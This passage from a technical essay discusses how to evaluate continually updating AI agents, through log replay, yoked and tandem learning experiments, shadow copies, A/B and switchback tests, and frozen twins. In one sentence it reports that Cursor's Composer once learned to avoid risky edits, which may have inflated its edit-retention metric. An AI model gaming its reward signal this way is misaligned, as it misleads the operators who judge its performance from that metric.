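Outside services and people remain a problem, as they do for any checkpoint. Planarian can keep branches separate on a remote service only if the service supports branching. A customer who has read the first copy's answer can't unread it. For the other copy's run, the evaluator must either simulate the customer, which introduces errors, or find another customer with a similar request.

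## Training one copy on another copy's experience

An evaluator can also use a log to train another copy of the agent. Suppose the data-analysis agent has updated itself for a month, and its operator wonders whether a different update rule would have worked better. The operator can't rerun the month but has the log. They could take the copy frozen at the start, train it on the log under the new rule, and compare it with the live agent on held-out tasks.

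Training one copy on another copy's experience assumes that a logged month teaches a learner what a live month would have taught it. This is true by definition if the copy has the same starting state, update rule and random numbers as the live agent, because the same history must then lead to the same final state. The evaluator learns nothing new from that case. If anything differs, the copy will start to favour different actions, and the log doesn't contain the results those actions would have had.

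### Yoked kittens and rabbits

Psychologists ran into this problem in 1963, when Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed kittens in pairs. As one kitten walked, a mechanism copied its movements to a basket carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens developed normal visually guided behaviour, such as reaching out their paws when lowered towards a surface.

This design is called a yoked control. One member of each pair, the master, influences what happens, and its yoked partner receives the same events at the same times whatever it does. Any later difference between them seems to show the effect of being in control. Cormier (1974) describes an eyelid experiment in which a signal came before a puff of air. The master could prevent the puff by blinking in time. If it didn't, both got the puff. The masters blinked at the signal more often than their partners did.

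Russell Church objected in 1964 that random differences between individuals could produce such a result even if control had no effect. Suppose half of all subjects start blinking after 5 puffs and the other half after 20, whether or not blinking prevents the puffs. The puffs stop once the master blinks. There are four equally likely pairs:

| Master needs | Partner needs | Puffs both receive | Master blinks? | Partner blinks? |
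|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

All the masters learn to blink, but only three-quarters of the partners do. Neither random assignment nor larger groups would fix this gap, because the errors don't cancel out. Too few puffs hold a slow learner back, but extra puffs don't help a fast one. Only the master is sure to get as many as it needs.

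Cormier tested the objection in three experiments with a total of 228 rabbits. The methods included matching the partners beforehand, swapping their roles and yoking a rabbit to itself. Cormier concluded that the difference between masters and partners in this task came from the bias Church had described.

The choice of measure can also create a difference, as Grau, Huie and colleagues explain in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (2012). They study rats with severed spinal cords. A master rat receives a shock whenever its leg drops, which makes the leg lift, and its partner receives the same shocks. Even a machine that learned nothing would keep its leg up more as a master than as a partner, because the master's leg lifts as soon as it drops, while a partner's leg that drops first stays down until the master's leg drops and triggers a shock. Grau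 and colleagues therefore measured how long each lift lasted. The lifts became longer in the masters but not in the partners, which wouldn't be expected from a machine that learned nothing.

*Metaplasticity and behavior* describes a later test in which every rat could control its own shocks. Former masters learned faster than rats that had never received shocks, but former partners failed to learn. So part of the gap between masters and partners came from harm to the partners. Replaying a log could similarly harm a copy of an agent, so an evaluator should also test a frozen twin that did no learning. Without that twin, the evaluator could mistake harm from the replay for a benefit of live learning.

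### Tandem learning in Atari games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an experiment on Held and Hein's, with programs that learn to play Atari video games in place of kittens. For each action available in a situation, the program's network estimates the total future reward, known as a Q-value. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. Suppose action a in situation s brings a reward r and leads to situation s′. Training then moves the estimate for a towards a target:

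Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action that looks best in s′, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network.

In the tandem set-up, an active agent plays the game and a passive agent plays only when the researchers test it. The two have the same design but different initial random weights, and they train on the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order. Ostrovski and colleagues ran this on 57 games, with 200 million steps of play in each run.

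The passive agent usually did much worse, even though the active agent had learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of situations, averaged over the games. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some Q-values, and the errors grew with training. The gap also appeared with other learning algorithms and in simpler tasks. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and most mistakes do no lasting damage.

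For example, suppose moving left is worth 5 points and moving right is worth 3. The active agent estimates both correctly, so it nearly always moves left. The passive agent correctly values left at 5 but overestimates right at 6. If it were playing, it would move right, get 3 points and lower its estimate. But it trains on the active agent's data, which contain hardly any moves to the right, so the error can persist until the test, when the passive agent moves right.

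### A copy that declines from the same starting point

Ostrovski and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, the forked tandem, to test whether the passive agents failed only because they started with different weights. They trained one agent as usual, copied it, and froze the original's weights. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore started with the same weights as the agent whose experience it was learning from.

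In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly. It fell more slowly when the copy trained on a fixed store of the last million steps before the split. That store came from many successive versions of the agent and so probably contained a wider range of actions.

In the forked tandem, a frozen twin and a copy that keeps updating share the twin's stream of experience, and the frozen twin performs better. The same update rule had produced a strong player while the agent was learning from its own games, but an evaluator who saw only the forked tandem result might conclude that the rule was harmful.

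### Tests of three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is bootstrapping, which means using the network's own estimates as training targets, so that one error can spread to others. The second is that the data contain too few examples of the actions the active agent avoids. The third is that the network generalises wrongly from common actions to rare ones. They varied the experiment to find out how much each contributed:

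| Change | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Take training targets from the active network | Gap only slightly smaller |
| Train a forked copy on the rewards that actually followed, without bootstrapping | Performance still collapses |
| Have the active agent make more random moves | Gap smaller |
| Have the game randomly repeat moves | No substantial change |
| Keep more of the active agent's old experience | Decline mostly slower, but not prevented |
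| Train the passive agent more on the same data | Performance worse |
| Train the passive network to match the active network's values for every action | Gap much smaller, and gone in some games |
| Share all layers but the last with the active network | Gap gone |

The first two rows show that bootstrapping is not the main cause of the passive copy's poor play. Using the active network's estimates as targets stopped the overestimation, but the copy still played badly. In the test without bootstrapping, the copy's predictions for the logged actions became accurate, but its play collapsed because it was wrong about actions that rarely appeared in the log.

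The data clearly matter. Random moves by the active agent provide examples of actions it would otherwise avoid, while random repeats by the game don't. The last two rows suggest that generalisation matters too. When the passive network has to learn only the final layer, it has less room to generalise in its own way and performs as well as the active one.

The most important remedy for evaluators is to give the learner some experience of its own. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and trained one of them on a mixture of both agents' experience. The gap between the agents was much smaller when 10% to 20% of the mixture was the learner's own experience, and it disappeared when the shares were equal.

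### What a failed replay can tell an evaluator

Suppose the frozen data-analysis agent scores 50 on held-out tasks, the live agent scores 60, and a copy that learned from the live agent's log under a new rule scores 45. The new rule may look harmful only because the copy got no feedback on its own behaviour. For example, the rule may have led the copy to favour a confusing type of chart that the live agent rarely made. Live users would have complained, and the copy could have learned to stop making those charts, but the log contains no such complaints. With a month of its own experience, the copy might have scored 65.

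The same problem arises if the evaluator retrains a fresh copy under the original rule to check the live agent's gain. If the copy scores 45, the live agent's 10-point gain is still real, because the held-out test measured it directly. The failure shows only that the log wasn't enough to reproduce the gain in that copy.

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If the copy under the new rule had scored 62, it would have beaten the live agent despite learning from another agent's mistakes. That result would be good evidence for the new rule if it held up in repeated runs.

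An evaluator with a simulator can also swap the roles, as Cormier did, by running each rule live once and then using it to train a fresh copy on the other rule's log. If one rule learns better from both logs, it is probably the better learner. If each rule beats the other on its own log, a single replay would have favoured the rule that produced the log.

### Agents that learn a model of the world

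A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The laws of motion in a simulated maze are the same for every agent, so a world model might learn them equally well from any agent's experience. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and then practises inside it, on 31 tasks that included simulated walking, object handling and simple games.

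The experiment compared three agents. The active agent acted and learned as usual. The tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order. From the start of training, the passive agent could use the active agent's entire log. Both offline agents tended to do worse than the active one, and the tandem agent often did worst.

In a maze task, only the active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often the places on each agent's final route appeared in the log. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The two offline agents had wandered into places where their world models were unreliable. In one case, the model showed the agent close to the goal when it was still far away.

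When Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, the performance gap between the two agents almost disappeared on one hopping task but remained large on a task with a four-legged robot. Even small differences in the starting weights made tandem agents perform worse.

The passive agent did worse when trained only on the second half of the log, when the active agent was already skilled, than when trained on the whole log. Operators who train only on successful runs may therefore be discarding the experience most useful to a new copy. Logs from an agent that deliberately explored unfamiliar situations worked better. Passive agents trained on these logs performed about as well as the exploring agent's own task policy in most cases, though on two hard tasks all the agents did poorly because much of the exploration had little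 to do with the task.

As in the Atari experiments, an offline agent improved greatly with a little experience of its own. The passive agent matched the active agent's performance when it added its own experience equal to 10% of the log. A version that collected new experience only when its world model made unusually large errors did about as well with an average of 5.67% of the log.

Passive agents sometimes learned faster at first because they could study the active agent's best runs from the start. An evaluator should therefore replay the log in its original order, or the copy may get an early lead that no live agent could have had.

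### Update rules designed for logs

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the method has strong safeguards. Conservative Q-learning is one method with such safeguards. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the dataset, so the agent is less likely to choose them.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022) replayed logs to several methods of this kind. They added logged steps to the training data one at a time, as if they came from the environment, and regularly tested the learners in simulated robot tasks. On a widely used set of logs, most methods reached at least 90% of their final score with half the data. Conservative Q-learning did best on most of these logs and maintained its performance as more data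 arrived. The order of the data made no significant difference.

A learner can do well on another copy's experience if its update rule is suited to such data. But a method that stays close to the logged behavior may not show what the learner would have discovered by itself. An operator who uses a safer update rule for the replay is no longer testing the live rule.

### How far this applies to language models

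Language-model agents should be less vulnerable in some ways. They begin with broad knowledge, and their usual updates don't involve choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Supervised fine-tuning, for instance, makes the recorded text more likely. It doesn't directly make an action more likely if the log never contains it, whereas a Q-network can overestimate that action's value.

Whether a log is usable depends on the update rule. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, another model's runs are suitable for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but not for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at a task. GRPO uses the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old versions of the learner give to a text, which is meaningful only if the old version wrote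 the text. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a variant of GRPO that learns from text by an earlier version of the model and has a proven lower bound on improvement.

Some experiments suggest that a model learns better from its own text even when the training method can also use text from another model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training models across languages, used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B. When trained on its own answers, the model beat its starting version in 10 of 14 settings. When trained on answers from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the answers, not to their quality. However, aya-3B is smaller than EuroLLM-9B, so quality is hard to rule out from this comparison alone.

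*Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more cleanly. Its method converts ordinary language models into diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words. The learner trained on either the teacher's writing or its own, with the same prompts and the same teacher scoring possible words in both cases. Training on its own writing gave consistent gains over training on the teacher's at two model sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

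But borrowed experience can also teach a model things it couldn't have discovered alone. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that it can show a learner behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, while a learner's own experience trains it on the situations it actually reaches. Gao and colleagues describe learning from others as more efficient, but with a risk that the data won't match the learner's own behaviour. ENGRAM's large gain from weight training, for example, came from material that included a stronger model's demonstrations.

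These results make a collapse like the one in Atari seem unlikely for most language models. Even in *CroCo*, borrowed answers mostly produced smaller gains, with no catastrophic forgetting. A modest handicap would still matter to an evaluator, because updating often adds only a few points.

None of these language-model studies repeats the tandem experiment, in which two copies of one agent learn from a single stream in the same order. Two copies of a language model would start out much more alike than EuroLLM and aya-3B, so the first part of the log would be nearly as good as the learner's own experience. The mismatch would grow as the live agent changed. Towards the end, the log might contain examples of a better agent's work but few of the mistakes that the copy still makes.

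When agents learn by updating their memory, one agent's notes may not help another. Lin and colleagues tested borrowed trading skills on three models, and the skills helped one far more than the other two. Copies of the same model should be able to use each other's notes more easily. But a copy that learned from another copy's log would still have no notes about mistakes that only it makes.

An evaluator can reduce the handicap by having the copy attempt some of the logged tasks, with the original files restored and real tools responding, and mixing these attempts into the replay. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trains coding agents on a related mixture of a student model's own steps and a stronger model's steps. The 10% share that was enough for Chen and colleagues' agents is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from simulated robots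 and simple games, and language-model agents may need a different share. The evaluator can increase the share until the copy's final score stops rising.

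## Running both copies in real use

Logs, simulators and replays can't show how real users would have responded to the other copy. An operator can find out more by running the updating agent and its frozen twin side by side, in one of three ways:

| Design | What it estimates | Which effects of a copy's actions it captures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow copy | Same-input gain on the live copy's stream | Only the live copy's | Computing a second set of answers |
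| Split traffic | Own-stream gain, if users don't affect each other | Follow-ups, changes in what users ask, users who leave | Some users have the worse copy throughout |
| Alternating periods | Own-stream gain for the whole system | Also effects that pass between users, if they fade quickly | Everyone has the worse copy part of the time |

### Shadow copies

A shadow copy receives every request the live copy does, but users don't see its answers. The frozen twin should usually be the shadow, because the updating agent needs users' reactions to its own answers. If the updating agent were the shadow, it would learn from another copy's experience, like the passive agents in the Atari experiments.

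Answering every request twice roughly doubles the computing bill, though the operator can run the shadow on only a sample of requests. No user gets a worse answer because of the test. Both copies also get the same requests, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. But users react only to the live answers, so the operator needs a judge to score the shadow's answers. A shadow that edits files needs its own copy of them, and it can't properly answer a follow-up question about a chart that only the live copy made.

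Testing driving software without letting its choices affect what happens next can be misleading. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the weights of two planners, which choose a car's path, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in turn. An open-loop test compared each planned path with the recorded one, so a bad choice did not affect what came next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drove for 20 simulated seconds. With one of the planners, 6 of 12 runs ended with a smaller open-loop error than the original version, but all 12 ended with a lower closed-loop score. Some of those declines were small enough to be chance. An operator who relied on the open-loop test would still have approved half of these updates.

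### Splitting traffic

In a split-traffic test, often called an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns each user to one copy. Randomly assigning each request instead would mix the two copies' effects, because a user's next request may depend on the last answer.

Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, proves that replaying the same prompts to two models and splitting live traffic between them estimate different quantities, however large the sample. In her example, two email-drafting models both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model also writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages users to try something harder. By the second round, 89% of its requests are difficult, compared with 11% of the old model's, so its overall success rate is lower, at 72.2% compared with 83.3%.

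On the old model's second-round requests, the new model would have been 4.4 points better. The shift to harder requests lowered its score by 15.6 points. Hannah Li turns this comparison into a check an operator can make before a live test. For example, if the new copy's success rate differs by 20 points between easy and hard requests, and past releases never moved more than 10% of requests from one kind to the other, the shift should lower its success rate by at most 2 points. If a shadow test then shows a gain of 5 points, splitting live traffic between the copies would probably produce the same winner.

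The share of requests sent to the frozen twin affects both how many correct answers are lost during the test and how precisely the test measures the difference between the agents. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and the updating agent is 5 percentage points more accurate. An even split loses 250 correct answers and gives a standard error of about 1 point. Sending the twin only 10% of requests loses 50 and raises the standard error to about 1.7 points. The real standard errors will be larger because requests from the same user tend to be alike.

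Running the test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. In a simplified model, Hannah Li shows that the error can grow as the interaction gets longer if users and the agent amplify small differences in each other's behaviour. In that case, adding users would improve precision more than lengthening the interactions.

A test on a small group can also miss benefits that appear only when most people use the new version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format at Roblox, a games platform. Tests before each of its two launches found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement, possibly because creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format once it was in use. They give no figures, and other things may have changed after the launches. They suggest including a stage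 that splits users evenly between the old and new versions, and checking whether the measured effect grows as the test group gets larger.

### Alternating periods

The operator can instead switch all users back and forth between the two copies, a design called a switchback experiment. Researchers used this design in the 1940s, alternating cows' diets to study the effect on milk yield.

Switchbacks suit systems where users affect each other. If Lyft gave half its passengers a new matching system, both halves would still compete for the same drivers. Lyft therefore ran extensive switchback tests before adopting its self-updating system everywhere, according to Behdin and colleagues.

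The main problem is carryover, where one copy's actions affect the next copy's results. A customer might see a product while one copy is in charge and buy it after the switch. Xiong and Chin (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, show that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but increases variance. Using data from a ride-sharing platform, they found a schedule that cut mean squared error by 33% compared with the platform's usual one.

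An operator can also discard the results from just after each switch, for the same reason that a learner might hold an action for a block of rounds. Under the model in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error of a standard switchback can't shrink faster than 1/∛T over T periods, so halving it takes at least eight times as many periods. Discarding the results from just after each switch lets the error shrink faster.

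Another problem is whether the updating agent should keep learning during the twin's turns. If it stops, it gets only about half its normal experience, and its notes may be out of date when it returns. If it continues, it learns from the twin's users.

### Learning from the other copy's users

Companies often train every version of a system on one shared log. In a comparison with a frozen twin, the shared log affects only the updating agent, because the twin doesn't learn. Suppose the twin often asks clarifying questions, which annoys its users but reveals what they want. The updating agent can learn from the replies without annoying its own users. It will look better than it would if it ran alone, and it will lose this source of information when the operator retires the twin.

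If the two copies keep separate logs, an updating agent that serves half the users gets only half the data it would have in full use, so the test may underestimate its gain.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, measured both problems in a simulated video service. For each user, the service picked one of 100 videos by predicting how likely the user was to finish it and how long they would watch. The two versions weighted these predictions slightly differently, and their models retrained after every 128 users, over 1.28 million users in all. Si ran the test 100 times and compared the results with what would have happened if each version had served everyone. The table gives the results for viewing time, including how often a standard test found a difference between two identical versions:

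| Training during the test | Bias | Standard deviation between tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn from all users | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| Each learns from its own users | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Neither learns | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Weighted training | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Separate logs removed most of the bias but made the results vary far more. The standard test, which should give false alarms 5% of the time, gave them 65% of the time because it treated users as independent, although everyone in a group depended on what one model had happened to learn. As with chance variation between runs, adding users doesn't remove this error. An operator could estimate it by running several updating copies, each with its own users. Freezing both versions left a large bias because it also removed the effects of further learning.

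Si's remedy, weighted training, trains each version on all the data but gives more weight to records that version would probably have produced itself. Suppose each version serves half the users, and 80% of records like a given one come from version A. That record gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when A trains and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when B trains. The method worked well for viewing time, but its false-alarm rate for the share of short videos was 45%. It may also help less with language-model agents, because if the two copies' answers are easy to tell apart, the weights approach 2 and 0, which amounts to keeping separate logs.

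Evidence of this contamination also comes from a real service. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a large recommendation system that promoted recent content in 25% of countries. Users elsewhere also began to watch more of it, particularly in countries whose tastes overlapped with the test countries'. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, but the result is what one would expect if the system had learned from one group and applied the lessons to the other. Assigning whole countries at random reduces the problem, since people in one country tend to watch similar things.

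In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tested another remedy, filtering the training log, in live advertising auctions. They trained a reference model while it served all the traffic, then trained others on logs from a period when it shared the traffic with an older model. For three days, five frozen models each served a fifth of the traffic. The reference paid 19.58 per click in local currency, while a model trained on the whole shared log paid 9.73. Another model's training log left out auctions where the older model had bid more than the new one would have, and that model paid 20.02. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because the 95% interval for the reference ran from 13.33 to 32.16 and overlapped with the others. A model trained only on the new model's own records paid 10.74, so contamination from the older model's records can't fully explain the low prices.

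Sharing data can even reverse the result when both versions learn. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers an algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far. Alone, it can settle on a poor option permanently. If it shares data with an algorithm that tries every option, it learns which is best without experimenting itself, so it appears to be the better algorithm. As a check, an operator can gradually give the apparent winner more traffic. If overall performance gets worse, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. This matters most when comparing two update rules.

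Copies can also affect each other through a shared environment, such as a codebase that one of them leaves tangled. Assigning each company or project to just one copy keeps the copies' files and training data more separate.

### An ageing twin

Suppose the data-analysis agent and its twin both score 60 in January. By October, the agent still scores 60 and the twin scores 45. The gain has grown from 0 to 15 points, but the agent may only have kept up with new products and renamed tables while the twin fell behind.

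Giving the October agent some January requests it never learned from, with January's files restored, can help tell these cases apart. If it scores 60, as the twin did in January, it has kept up without getting better at the old work. If it scores 70, it has also learned something that would have helped in January.

Keeping up is still a real benefit compared with never updating. But few operators would leave an agent untouched for nine months, so a January twin can make continual updating look better than it would against the operator's real alternative. One solution is to refresh the twin on a schedule, by freezing a new copy of the agent every three months. Another is to keep copies of several ages. They might score as follows on October's requests:

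| Copy | Score in October | Improvement on the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | |
| April | 52 | 7 |
| July | 57 | 5 |
| Current | 60 | 3 |

An operator who had kept only the July copy would see a gain of 3 points, which is the right figure for deciding whether to undo the latest updates. The older copies show how the full 15 points built up, and they can also reveal a slow decline. If each quarter's updates lowered performance by 1 point, a refreshed twin might never show a clear difference, but the original copy would be 4 points ahead after a year, provided its own performance hadn't also declined.

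Each extra copy requires more computation, and in a split-traffic test it also needs its own users. A reasonable compromise is to run one recent twin continuously and test the older copies as shadows on a small sample of requests. If the operator changes the agent's tools, every copy should get the new tools, or the old copies may fail for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Companies that update agents in use

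*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward used to train Cursor's suggestion tool: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect its data, then trains the next one.

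Composer goes through a set of tests before each release. Jackson and colleagues also report a split-traffic test in which Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. They don't give margins of error or say how old the comparison version was. Edits may have stayed more often partly because Composer avoided risky ones, as it once learned to do.

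Other companies update more slowly. At Airbnb, customer-support staff rate a model's suggested replies and point out missing information as they work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) that this shortened the retraining cycle from months to weeks and that staff adopted 4.5% more suggestions in a pilot. Microsoft's Foundry service uses records of an agent's work to propose and rank changes to its instructions, skills and model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

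### Locked and adaptive medical software

Regulators of medical software distinguish locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. Statisticians have proposed guarantees that an adaptive version will do little or no worse than the locked one.

Averaging the two versions' predictions limits how much worse the hospital can do than if it used the locked version alone. Suppose each version predicts the probability that a patient will become seriously ill. The hospital starts by giving them equal weight. After each patient, it multiplies each version's weight by the probability that version gave to what happened, so the more accurate version gains influence. If accuracy is measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, the average's total loss can exceed the locked version's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.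 This is because the average gives the whole series of outcomes at least half the probability that the locked version gave it. Over 1,000 patients, the extra loss is at most 0.0007 per patient, however badly the adaptive version performs.

This is a same-input guarantee, because it scores both versions on the same patients and their actual outcomes. A warning can change the outcome it predicts, for example by leading a doctor to treat someone who then stays well. The guarantee still holds for the recorded outcomes, but it doesn't show that patients did as well as they would have if the locked version had been in use.

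### Continual updating or tested releases

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable measure of its performance and its world is too complex for any fixed version to master. A fixed agent gets worse as the world changes, and with periodic retraining it still gets worse until someone intervenes. They say a fixed agent can also become unsafe as conditions change, in response to the objection that it is safer because people can test it thoroughly.

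Their main examples are stronger evidence for learning from users than for learning without pause. Lyft's system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, and Cursor's suggestion tool improved on its previous version. But neither was compared with a system that learned from the same feedback and released a tested version every month.

One argument for tested releases is that an update invalidates a model's safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, since these apply only to a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of this certification the main drawback of continual learning, ahead of computing time. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) adds that in safety-critical uses, regulators or internal auditors may require a complete re-evaluation after an update.

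Good enough tests can also stop harmful updates. In the driving experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, none of the main methods produced a final version that measurably beat the original in closed-loop tests, so a careful operator would have kept the original. However, the researchers simulated the updates by regrouping existing recordings, not by following changes over time. The original therefore could not become outdated, which is the main problem continual updating is meant to solve.

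Frequent testing doesn't have to use the full benchmark each time. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions adaptively, they estimated its full-benchmark score from 200 questions, 38.5% of the total, with an average error of about 1 point. Strict testing still delays useful updates, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter checks for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

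Cursor's practice lies between the two positions, since Composer keeps learning but each version must pass tests before release. These tests can catch a sudden loss of skill, but not effects that take weeks to appear. At one release every five hours, Composer could go through 144 versions in 30 days. If customers take a month to change what they ask for, no version is in use long enough to measure its effect on them. The operator would have to compare Composer, over the whole month of updates, with a twin that had served its own customers for the same month.
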